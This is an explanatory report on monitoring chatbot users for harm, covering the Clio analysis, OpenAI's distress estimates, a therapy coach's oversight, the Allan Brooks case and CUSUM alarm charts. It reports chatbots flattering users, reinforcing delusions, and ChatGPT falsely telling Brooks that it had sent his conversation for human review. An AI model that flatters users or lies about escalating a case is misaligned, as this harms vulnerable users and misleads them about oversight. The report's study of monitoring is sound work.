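In a related method called audit and feedback, someone reviews doctors' records, compares their practice with a standard and tells them the result. A clinic might learn, for example, that only 60% of its patients with diabetes have had a recommended eye examination.

The Cochrane review *Audit and feedback* (Ivers et al., 2012) examined 140 trials. The median improvement in how often professionals followed the desired practice was 4.3 percentage points. A quarter of the results showed almost no improvement, and another quarter showed 16 points or more. Feedback seemed to work better when initial performance was poor and when the feedback came with clear targets and an action plan. A 2025 update of 292 trials found an average improvement of 6.2 points.

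These results support the idea that feedback works best where there is a problem and a plan to fix it. But they mostly concern outputs, such as eye examinations, not how patients fare afterwards.

Another Cochrane review, *Routine provision of feedback from patient-reported outcome measurements to healthcare providers* (Gibbons, Porter and colleagues, 2021), is closer to outcome monitoring. It covers trials across medicine in which patients described their own health and clinicians or patients received the results. The effect on quality of life was 0.15, the same as the average effect of feedback on symptoms in psychotherapy, so small benefits from this kind of feedback are not unique to therapy.

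### What an AI alarm needs

An alarm will probably do little if the AI developer hasn't worked out how to respond to it. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* (2024) treats a warning as the "if" in an if-then rule and a specific action as the "then". A chatbot could respond to a warning by asking follow-up questions and offering to put the user in touch with a person if the answers suggest danger. If many users of one feature are getting worse, the developer could withdraw it while staff investigate.

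Software can carry out an agreed response every time, whereas therapists may leave reports unread. Warnings that staff must act on could still go unread, though. An automatic message may also be much weaker than a conversation with a therapist who knows the patient, and whether it would work can't be judged from the therapy trials. Showing users their own falling scores could also discourage the most vulnerable.

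A developer could test this with a trial far larger than any in therapy. If 5.4% of users were deteriorating, the company would need about 23,200 users in total to detect a response that reduced this to 4.6%, which is a small number for a popular chatbot. It should measure the effect with different questions from those that trigger the alarm, and preferably also with events such as hospital visits or lost jobs. Otherwise, the response could seem to work when it had only taught people to give more cheerful answers.

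## Can harm to users be found in conversation records?

Conversation records are the stored messages between users and an AI system, with their times and account data. They can contain things that people tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

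Conversation records are good evidence of what people say to a chatbot and what it replies, but much weaker evidence of outcomes, because most of what happens to users afterwards takes place outside the conversation.

### How Clio groups conversations

No company can have staff read millions of conversations a day, so developers use AI models to read them. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find out how people use Claude without showing their conversations to its analysts. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Clio*:

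1. A model reads each conversation in a large sample and writes a short summary, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries whose numbers are similar.
3. A model gives each group a title and a description, again without identifying details.
4. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.
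5. Another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information and removes any that contain it.
6. Analysts browse the groups, which the system arranges from broad topics down to narrow ones.

Suppose a woman asks Claude to help her complain about mould in her flat, and gives her address and her landlord's name. The summary of her conversation might be "user wants help writing a complaint about damp housing". An analyst would see only a group of conversations called something like "letters to landlords" and its size.

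The researchers tested Clio on about 20,000 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. It recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a million real conversations, the most common use was programming.

Anthropic's safety staff have also used Clio, and a few of them can trace suspicious groups of conversations back to accounts. They found a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although each conversation looked harmless alone. They also found mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers, the models that sort messages into categories such as "harmful". The classifiers had missed some harmful text when users asked Claude to translate it, and had flagged harmless requests for help with CVs.

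### What the privacy steps hide

The spam network was easy to find because many accounts were doing the same thing. But a person who slowly becomes deluded may discuss physics, religion and a failing marriage on different days, and Clio would probably put those conversations in three different groups.

The minimum group size can also hide rare harms. If one conversation in 10,000 showed a user losing touch with reality, a sample of a million would contain about 100 such conversations. With a minimum of 200 accounts, Clio would leave them out of its results even if it put them all in one group. Anthropic could lower the minimum, but a description of a very small group is more likely to identify someone.

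A more basic limit is that Clio counts conversations, not people. Someone who talks to Claude 50 times in two months appears as 50 separate summaries. Because the system removes the link between them, an analyst can't see that they came from one person who was getting worse, or ask her how she is now. The privacy objections to collecting intimate data are a good reason to accept this limit in routine research, but the limit rules out monitoring individuals' outcomes.

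*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (Anthropic, 2025) has the same limit. Anthropic used Clio to examine about 4.5 million conversations and classed 2.9% of them as emotional or personal. Users' language tended to become slightly more positive as these conversations went on. Anthropic warned that it couldn't claim lasting emotional benefits because it had measured only the language used within single conversations.

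### Conversations that may weaken users' judgment

Researchers can also search for a specific harm instead of grouping conversations by topic. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used a model to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for their potential to "disempower" users. A conversation could do this by leaving someone with false beliefs about the world, replacing their values with Claude's verdicts, or leading them to act in ways that don't reflect their values. For example, Claude might assure a user that strangers really are following him, call someone's partner "toxic", or write a break-up message that the user sends word for word.

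Severe cases were rare. The model flagged a severe potential for false beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted values in one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in one in 6,000. At the first rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have about 770 such conversations daily.

The word "potential" matters because the researchers usually couldn't see whether a user had come to believe or do anything. In a few conversations, the user came back and described the result, such as regretting a message that Claude had written. But the records show such outcomes only when users choose to return and mention them, and someone who lost a friend over such a message may never have connected the loss with Claude.

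Users rated conversations with greater potential for disempowerment more favourably. Ratings were lower than usual when users seemed to have acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but not when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. This is further evidence that thumbs-up ratings are a poor guide to outcomes, since people who have been misled don't know it.

### OpenAI's estimates of distress

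OpenAI has estimated how many people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. Its latest published figures appear to be in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025).

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

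For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent roughly 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. These estimates are a good reason to take the problem seriously, but they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse. People who are already suicidal may turn to it for help, and they would be included in the 0.15% even if it helped them.

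The estimates are also uncertain. OpenAI calls them an initial analysis and notes that such rare events are hard to measure, because a system that catches most real cases will also flag some people by mistake. OpenAI doesn't report how often the system wrongly flags users or misses real cases. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, these errors would make up most of the 0.07%. The system could also have missed many people who were ill but wrote nothing unusual.

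More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI by writing ideal answers, reviewing its definitions or rating replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from different models and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other about whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. This is fair agreement but far from a firm standard, because two people guessing at random would have agreed 50% of the time if half of the replies had been undesirable.

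These ratings support the claim that ChatGPT's replies improved. They don't show whether the estimated shares of users in distress are accurate. Checking that would require clinicians to interview a sample of flagged and unflagged users. Automated tests gave more favorable results than the clinicians did. On difficult conversations about psychosis and similar problems, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92%, but that comparison was with an earlier version of GPT-5, so it can't be compared directly with the clinicians' figures.

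### The study of 350,000 coaching conversations

A company that offers AI support to therapy patients should find it easier to detect harm, because it knows what the conversations are for. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, has an AI coach that patients can talk to between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 of these conversations over ten months.

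Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which forbid it from diagnosing, prescribing or handling a crisis. Before each release, the company tests the coach on simulated clients. One asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that he is taking more medicine than his doctor prescribed.

During real conversations, a separate model checks each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms or violence at home. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Unlike a general chatbot, this system can warn somebody who already knows the client.

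Another model then scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and social workers review some of the conversations, mainly those with safety alerts, low scores or unusual length. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations, which can show the company what its automated scoring misses.

The reviewers found that the safety model was interrupting people who described symptoms of panic and sending them to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the model's threshold. They also found that the coach was siding with clients in their quarrels with other people. The company traced this partly to the coach's memory, which built up the client's version of events over many messages, and reduced the problem by shortening the memory.

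Reviewers confirmed problems about four times as often in conversations with low automated scores as in the others. Scult and colleagues don't report the two rates behind this ratio or the share of problems that the automated scoring missed, and neither can be calculated from the ratio alone. Suppose the scoring flags 100 of every 1,000 conversations, and reviewers find problems in 20% of those and 5% of the rest. The ratio would be four to one, but the scoring would have missed 45 of the 65 conversations with problems.

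The study also reports changes that resemble outcomes. In 61.9% of conversations, the client's language became more positive or hopeful by the end, and in 64.9% the client expressed more motivation or readiness to act. But an AI model judged these changes from the text, and a client who sounds hopeful at night may feel no better in the morning. Some clients may also have sounded more positive in their last message out of politeness. People tend to open such an app when they feel bad, so some would have cheered up anyway, and the study had no comparison group to show how many.

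Every member of the research team works for Grow Therapy, advises it or collaborates with it. The study still describes well how to review conversations, and its use of random samples is worth copying. But it is not evidence that the coach helped clients or left them unharmed. Grow Therapy is unusually well placed to find out, because each client has a therapist who could collect symptom scores before and after the client starts using the coach.

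### Allan Brooks's million words

Checking messages one at a time works best when a single message is enough to show the danger. It works badly for harm that builds up over weeks, because each message may seem only a little too friendly or too certain.

Dohnány and colleagues simulated how this might happen. They had one copy of a model play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play a chatbot, and ran 300 conversations of ten turns each about a worrying event at work. Each one's paranoia increased the other's. Models playing people are weak evidence about real people, but the simulation shows how a chatbot can adapt to a user's fears without any single reply being shocking.

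In a much longer, real case, Allan Brooks, a Canadian, talked with ChatGPT for nearly a month in May 2025, and it persuaded him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They run to more than a million words (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*).

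Two months before these conversations, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published classifiers for studying users' emotional wellbeing. Adler ran them on part of the transcripts. In a sample of about 200 ChatGPT messages, they flagged more than 85% for unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming that he was special.

Single messages showed signs of trouble, but none would have justified an alarm, because chatbots also agree with users and affirm them in harmless conversations, such as when they agree with a programmer about a bug or praise a child's poem. The warning sign was that ChatGPT rarely disagreed over hundreds of messages while Brooks's claims became more extreme. To detect that, a company would have to add up the flags for each account and know how often they occur in ordinary use. Adler ran the classifiers afterwards, so his analysis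 doesn't show whether OpenAI was using them on live conversations at the time.

Brooks also reported the harm himself. When he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know, it falsely replied that it had sent the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the "severe psychological impact" on him, giving the company a first-hand account of harm that no classifier could have supplied. The reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When he complained that nobody had read his message, he received general advice about checking ChatGPT's answers.

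*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusions, including dangerous ones. But the researchers studied people already known to have had delusions. To learn how well such replies predict harm, they would also need conversations in which a chatbot was just as agreeable and the user came to no harm.

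In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) argues that safety tests should follow whole conversations, recording when a chatbot first confirms a false belief and whether it later corrects itself. Many tests use a single message, and newer ones tend to stop after about five turns, while harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges. But one existing test has 12 turns, and OpenAI has published results from a 40-turn test. In that test, its August 2025 model behaved worse as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was steadier.

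OpenAI has also begun to carry information from one conversation to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes when it detects a serious risk. ChatGPT can use them for a limited time in later conversations. In OpenAI's internal tests of risk that emerged across several conversations, safe replies increased by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 52% in those involving harm to others.

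OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for accuracy, which suggests that some contained mistakes, and these could carry over into later conversations. The notes also cover only self-harm and harm to others, so a case like Brooks's, in which the main sign was a growing delusion, might not produce one.

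### Who reads the flagged conversations

The OpenAI staff who read flagged conversations also check possible signs of acute distress before the company alerts a teenager's parents. OpenAI doesn't say how many reviewers it has or how many conversations they read.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. This fits OpenAI's own estimate that 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning in a week. Spending ten minutes on each person would take reviewers 200,000 hours, which is a week's work for 5,000 full-time staff.

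OpenAI doesn't need a person to read every such conversation, since ChatGPT can give a crisis line's number immediately. But when a case needs human judgment, a long wait for review can make accurate detection useless. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If that figure is right, the failure came after the messages were flagged. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

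Hiring more reviewers would help only up to a point. Grow Therapy had about 1,160 conversations a day, so a dozen reviewers could have read them all at five minutes each. But people who read hundreds of harmless conversations become likely to miss a dangerous one. Scult and colleagues cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour.

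People also read conversations for other reasons. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, including sensitive and personal ones, to help improve OpenAI's models. So a company can have many people reading conversations but very few who can respond to a user in danger.

### Studies that measured people

The best-known attempt to measure effects on users directly is a randomised trial by MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence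 on the chatbot and problematic use. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT but used it for only about five minutes a day on average.

By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised less with other people. The trial can't show that ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant used it. People who used it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. It's unclear whether heavier use caused this, because the researchers didn't randomise how much people used ChatGPT, and lonely people may seek it out. Dohnány and colleagues note that the most isolated participants accounted for many of the negative outcomes.

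The study did randomly assign people to kinds of conversation, so it supports conclusions about how those kinds affected them. People told to discuss personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence. A classifier that looked for emotional language would probably flag the personal conversations but not those of someone who asks for advice on every small decision, so it could miss much of the dependence.

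These effects were small, and the trial was not large enough to rule out others. With about 327 people for each kind of text or voice, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations between two kinds. A smaller difference could still matter across hundreds of millions of users. Four weeks is also a short time for friendships to change.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports a British trial with 2,302 participants. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. An automated review of the transcripts found few breaches of good safety practice. Yet two to three weeks later, these participants' wellbeing was no better than that of people who had only had a casual conversation with the chatbot, which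 nobody could have learned from the transcripts.

Experiments can also reveal harm from replies that users like. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal conflicts with a flattering or a less flattering model. Those who talked to the flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace, but they rated its replies more highly. Willingness to make peace is not quite an outcome, but it is closer to one than a rating is.

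Usage figures are easier to collect than any of this, and companies often publish them when people ask about harm. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that this figure is an average and that fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. A low average is reassuring only if harm is spread evenly. If harm is concentrated among heavy users, as the MIT trial suggests it might be, the 2% are the ones to study. In a group of five million teenagers, 2% would be 100,000 people, and OpenAI's figures don't show how they are doing.

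Hospitals see some of the most serious outcomes. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that at one large medical centre, 61% of the patients whose psychosis seemed to involve a chatbot were having their first episode. A developer that tried to protect only users who mentioned a previous diagnosis would probably miss most people like these. But a hospital doesn't know how many chatbot users stayed well, so it can't calculate the risk without data from the companies.

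### What text can show

Anyone who reads a transcript can see some harms, such as a chatbot stating the wrong dose of a medicine, encouraging a delusion or ignoring a plea for help. Outsiders can find manipulative patterns the same way. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that testers found ChatGPT inviting teenagers to keep talking even in a crisis, although OpenAI disputes the testing.

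A user's state of mind is harder to judge from a transcript. Morrin points out that two people can write similar things in very different mental states, and that some of the psychiatric patients at highest risk say the least. Morrin therefore recommends asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would still consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue, then finding out how they slept and what they did. Clinicians could also collect suspected cases, with patients' consent to link their transcripts to their medical records.

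| Harm | What conversation records can show | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous or false reply | The reply itself | Follow-up, to learn whether the user acted on it |
| Suicidal or delusional thoughts | What the user chooses to write | An assessment by a clinician |
| A delusion that grows over weeks | A pattern, if the company follows one account over time | Repeated questions about the user's beliefs, sleep and daily life |
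| Loneliness or depression that the user doesn't mention | Little beyond hours of use | Regular surveys, including of people who stop using the chatbot |
| Self-harm, hospital stays or debt | Only what the user reports | Linked medical or financial records |
| Harm caused by the chatbot, as opposed to harm that would have happened anyway | Suggestive timing at most | A randomised experiment or a good comparison group |

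Conversation records are most useful for correcting a chatbot's behaviour and for deciding which users to ask further questions. If a company surveyed a random sample of users and had permission to analyse their conversations, it could find out which patterns in the text predict that users get worse. It could then use those patterns to monitor everyone else, as long as it repeated the survey when the model or its users changed.

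### The choice of categories and classifiers

Automated analysis applies the same definitions to every conversation, but it still depends on the developer's opinion because the developer writes those definitions. OpenAI's estimates cover psychosis, mania, suicide and emotional reliance. The company left out most depression, which is much more common, because its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases. Someone who tells ChatGPT every night that nothing gives her pleasure any more, but never mentions suicide, might not be counted in any of these categories.

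Developers also decide where a category begins. OpenAI, for example, has to decide when enjoying conversations with a chatbot becomes "exclusive attachment". A stricter definition would make the problem look smaller even if users were no better off. OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because its definitions and tools will change, so a future fall in the figures could come from a new definition. Running the old classifier alongside the new one for a few months would help to show how much of a fall came from the change in definition.

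The same judgment affects quality scores. In one of Scult and colleagues' simulated conversations, a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder, and the coach agrees that she should step back from the friendship. The automated evaluator rated the coach's empathy "good" and the conversation overall "acceptable", but rated flattery, effectiveness and respect for the coach's role "unacceptable". A company that tracked only empathy would have counted this conversation as a success.

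Asking a second model to check the first doesn't remove the problem if the same company wrote the instructions for both. It would help more if clinicians outside the company wrote the definitions, labelled a random sample that included unflagged conversations, and published how often the classifier disagreed with them. Outsiders can already do a little of this. OpenAI had released its wellbeing classifiers to the public, so Adler could run them without the company's help, but only on the conversations that Brooks chose to give him.

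## Can alarms be raised by rule instead of by judgment?

A fixed rule can raise an alarm without anyone having to judge, after seeing the figures, whether they look bad enough. People still have to decide what counts as a harm, how often it normally happens and how large a rise matters, but they can do so before the results come in.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose 0.15% of a chatbot's conversations contain a certain harm, and a classifier flags conversations that seem to contain it. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful conversations it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of harmless conversations it doesn't flag, is 99%. Out of 100,000 conversations, 150 are harmful, and the classifier flags 135 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,850 harmless ones, or about 999. So only 135 of the 1,134 flags, or about 12%, are correct.

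False alarms are common because there are so many harmless conversations. Even if a classifier caught every harmful conversation, only 13% of its flags would be correct. Raising its specificity to 99.9% would increase that share to 57%.

The share of conversations flagged, 1.13%, is also more than seven times the true rate of harm. A developer that knew the classifier's error rates exactly could correct for this:

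true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate) = (1.1335% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.15%

But the correction is sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate. If that rate were 1.1%, the same number of flags would imply a true rate of only 0.04%.

A safer method is to have people check random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations and find harm in 119, then read 20,000 unflagged ones and find harm in three. The estimated rate is 1.13% × 11.9% + 98.87% × 0.015%, which again comes to 0.15%. Most of the conversations they read are unflagged and harmless, and even 20,000 may be too few, since the count of three could easily have been one or seven by chance.

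### The cumulative sum chart

A developer that ran an ordinary significance test every week to check whether the rate had risen would get too many false alarms. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes how McPherson, a statistician, explained this problem in clinical trials. Ten evenly spaced tests of accumulating data, each with a nominal 5% risk of a false positive, carry a combined risk of about 19%.

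The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for continuous checking. E. S. Page developed it for factories in 1954, and Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, adapted it to surgery. It works like this:

1. Choose the normal rate of harm and the higher rate that the chart should detect.
2. Give each case a score, the logarithm of how much likelier its result would be at the higher rate than at the normal one. This is called a log-likelihood ratio.
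3. Add the score to the running sum, but if the sum falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Sound the alarm when the sum reaches a preset threshold.

Suppose a harm normally appears in 0.1% of conversations, and the developer wants to know if that rate doubles to 0.2%. Each conversation changes a running sum. A harmful conversation is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.002/0.001) = 0.693. A harmless one is slightly less likely, so it adds ln(0.998/0.999), or about −0.001. With a threshold of 4.5, seven harms in quick succession would raise the alarm. At the normal rate, 1,000 conversations contain one harm on average, so the sum gains about 0.69, loses about 1, and tends to fall.

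Without the floor at zero, a year of good results would push the sum far below zero, and a later run of harm would have to bring it all the way back up before it could trigger an alarm.

If the rate doubles, the average change per conversation is 0.002 × 0.693 − 0.998 × 0.001, or about 0.000387 using unrounded inputs. Dividing 4.5 by this change gives a delay of about 11,600 conversations. That is somewhat too high, because it ignores the floor that keeps the sum from falling further. A fuller calculation gives about 9,700.

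The same calculation at the normal rate gives one false alarm per 350,000 conversations or so, on average. If reviewers checked 1,000 random conversations a day, they would notice a doubling after about ten days and have a false alarm roughly once a year. If a developer could check a million a day, it would get about three false alarms daily with this threshold. Raising the threshold to 12 would reduce that to one in almost two years, and the developer would still notice a doubling within an hour, after about 29,000 conversations.

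Surgery has far fewer cases but more frequent harm. Steiner and colleagues used records of 6,994 heart operations at a British centre, where 6.6% of patients died within 30 days. Their threshold of 4.5 would give a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or once in nine years at that centre. It would detect a doubling of the odds of death after about 215 patients. A simpler chart, which adds up actual deaths minus expected deaths, needed 485 patients to detect the same change with the same rate of false alarms.

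They calculated these averages by dividing the range between zero and the threshold into about 250 steps. They used the mix of patients to work out the probability that the next patient would move the sum from any step to any other, then solved for the average number of patients before the sum crossed the threshold. An outsider who knew the rule could repeat the calculation.

*Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* (2018) points out, however, that setting a threshold by the average time to a false alarm doesn't control the risk at every moment. If the average is 350 days, there is still a roughly 8% chance of a false alarm in the first 30.

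The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. Ten harmful conversations with the same person would add 6.9 and trigger the alarm on their own, so a developer that wants to detect a general rise should count each user once.

The chart can monitor outcomes as well as outputs. If 5% of surveyed users normally deteriorate, the same method would detect a rise to 10% after roughly 220 answers.

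### Risk adjustment

A CUSUM can allow for how ill the patients are, as New York's surgical report cards do. Steiner and colleagues score each patient using the risk of death estimated before the operation. On a chart that looks for a doubling of the odds of death, if a patient with risk p dies, the total rises by ln(2/(1 + p)), and if the patient survives, it falls by ln(1 + p).

For a patient with a 2.5% risk of death, a death adds 0.67 and survival subtracts 0.02. For a patient with a risk of about 54%, a death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43. The death of a low-risk patient is therefore stronger evidence that something has gone wrong than the death of a high-risk patient.

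The adjustment changed the conclusions in two of the examples. Trainee surgeons had a death rate of only 2.5%, and an unadjusted chart signalled in early 1995 that they were doing unusually well. But they had the easier cases, and when an operation became difficult, an experienced surgeon took over and any death counted against that surgeon. After adjustment, the trainees were doing about as well as expected. An experienced surgeon set off an alarm for too many deaths in late 1994, which also disappeared after adjustment.

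A chatbot developer would need a similar adjustment. If it launches a companionship feature that attracts lonely people, the share of users in distress will rise even if the feature does no harm. The developer could estimate each user's risk from a survey at sign-up. It should not adjust for anything the chatbot may have changed, such as a mood score taken six months later, because doing so could hide harm the chatbot caused.

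Whoever estimates the risk can bias the result. The risk score that Steiner and colleagues used leaves out lung disease and the technical difficulty of a patient's arteries, although both matter. Surgeons judge these partly by impression, so a surgeon could exaggerate them, knowingly or not, and always seem to do better than predicted. A developer that rated its own users' vulnerability could do the same.

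### Bristol and Shipman

Two British scandals led statisticians to ask whether a rule would have raised the alarm sooner. Too many babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the 1980s and 1990s. Spiegelhalter (1999) compared the hospital's results with those of other specialist centres for the public inquiry. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered more than 200 patients before his arrest in 1998.

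Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, retrospectively applied their test to both sets of records. The test adds up the same kind of scores as a CUSUM but has no floor at zero. With reasonable thresholds, it could have raised an alarm in Bristol once the national register of heart operations for 1991 was published. For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and on whom the researchers compared him with. A third set of records, from a team of heart surgeons in London, produced no alarm.

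*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a woman Shipman killed in January 1986, the 65th of his 215 confirmed victims. An alarm at the end of 1985 would have come before about 150 of the confirmed murders, while one in 1997 would have come near the end of them. The test applied a fixed rule both times, so the difference in timing came from choices that people had to make before applying it.

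Spiegelhalter and Best also stress that the earlier date is only theoretical, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual family doctors. Researchers who look back at a known murderer also can't easily tell how many innocent doctors the rule would have flagged. A later study ran CUSUM charts on 1,009 family doctors for 1993 to 1999, and 12 of them, including Shipman, crossed the threshold. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures.

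One real case among 12 alarms is about 8%, close to the classifier's 12%. But a dozen doctors is a small number to investigate, and according to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, which examined the deaths of babies at a hospital in Chester, Shipman's alarm would have come about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. According to the same evidence, the alarm alone would have shown that his patients' death rate was unusual and that care homes didn't explain it, but not that he was a murderer.

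### A chart in use in maternity units

England now uses a CUSUM across its maternity services. The Maternity Outcomes Signal System counts stillbirths and deaths within 28 days among babies born at full term. NHS England, which runs the system, chose outcomes that are often caused by poor care and seldom by known medical conditions, which reduces the need for risk adjustment. Each unit's expected number of deaths depends on its number of births and the national average over three years.

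The chart tests for at least a doubling of the expected rate and updates every day. An amber signal represents 95% confidence and a red one 99%. According to NHS England's *MOSS chart interpretation guide*, a signal is a prompt to investigate and doesn't necessarily mean a unit is unsafe. After a red signal, the sum resets to zero so the chart can detect another rise.

Even at 99% confidence, about a third of alarms can be false. Suppose that two of 100 units have a real problem. If the alarm catches both and has a 1% chance of sounding at each of the other 98, it will produce about one false alarm for every two real ones.

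The response to a signal also follows a rule. Senior staff must complete a safety check within eight working days, and after a red signal someone from outside the organisation must challenge their findings. NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) reports that the system, when applied to past data, would have produced signals at units that later had problems. That is encouraging, but it would be more informative alongside the number of signals at units that did not later have problems.

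### Small groups and many charts

An average can hide a group that is doing badly. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's conversations are with teenagers who use a particular feature, and their rate of harm rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The overall rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.108%, which a chart designed to detect a doubling would almost certainly miss. A separate chart for those teenagers would raise an alarm after roughly 1,800 of their conversations.

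A developer doesn't know in advance which group will be harmed, so it may want hundreds of charts, for different ages, languages, features and kinds of use. If it tests 1,000 groups once each at the usual 5% level, it should expect about 50 false alarms even when nothing has changed.

England's healthcare regulator had this problem on a much larger scale. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that tracked deaths in about 1,200 categories of patient at 160 hospital organisations, potentially about 200,000 charts at once. Requiring enough evidence to prevent every false alarm would have let real problems go unnoticed, so the statisticians instead tried to keep the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, below 10%.

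The usual methods for this move the threshold as new data arrive, which the team found hard to justify to the public. In their experience the threshold generally settled near a probability of 0.001, so they fixed it there. At that level, testing 1,000 groups once would produce one false alarm on average. Once the smallest categories were merged, the regulator received about 30 alerts a quarter, a number its staff could investigate.

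### Baselines that do not stay still

All these charts compare against a normal rate, which a new AI product doesn't have. An early sample may be too small to estimate one reliably. If reviewers find ten harms in 10,000 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. A chart that assumes 0.1% would drift towards an alarm whenever the true rate was above about 0.144%, even if nothing had got worse.

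A baseline can also be unusually good by chance. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a hospital organisation in Somerset that had 37 cases of a dangerous bloodstream infection one year and 23 the next. The government based its targets on the 23. The organisation then had 40, 41 and 38 cases, missing its target three years running, although it was probably no worse than before. Averaging several periods would have given a fairer baseline.

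The regulator compared hospitals with their own past and with each other. The first comparison detects changes but misses hospitals that have always been bad. The second can reveal long-standing problems if the hospitals' patients are similar enough. Comparing chatbots with each other would require rival developers to measure the same thing.

Models change too, often every few weeks. If a developer resets the sum to zero with each release, and reviewers need ten days to detect a doubling, weekly releases could prevent the chart from ever raising an alarm. Carrying the sum over avoids this but makes it harder to tell which version caused the rise. The developer could run one continuous chart for the whole product and start a new one for each version.

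A new classifier causes even more trouble. In the earlier example, if the true harm doubled from 0.15% to 0.30%, the number of flags would increase by only about 12%. A fall in specificity from 99% to 98.87% would have almost the same effect. On a chart of raw flags, a serious rise in harm can therefore look the same as a tiny change in the classifier. This is a strong reason to base the main chart on conversations that people have checked and to use the classifier mostly for finding cases.

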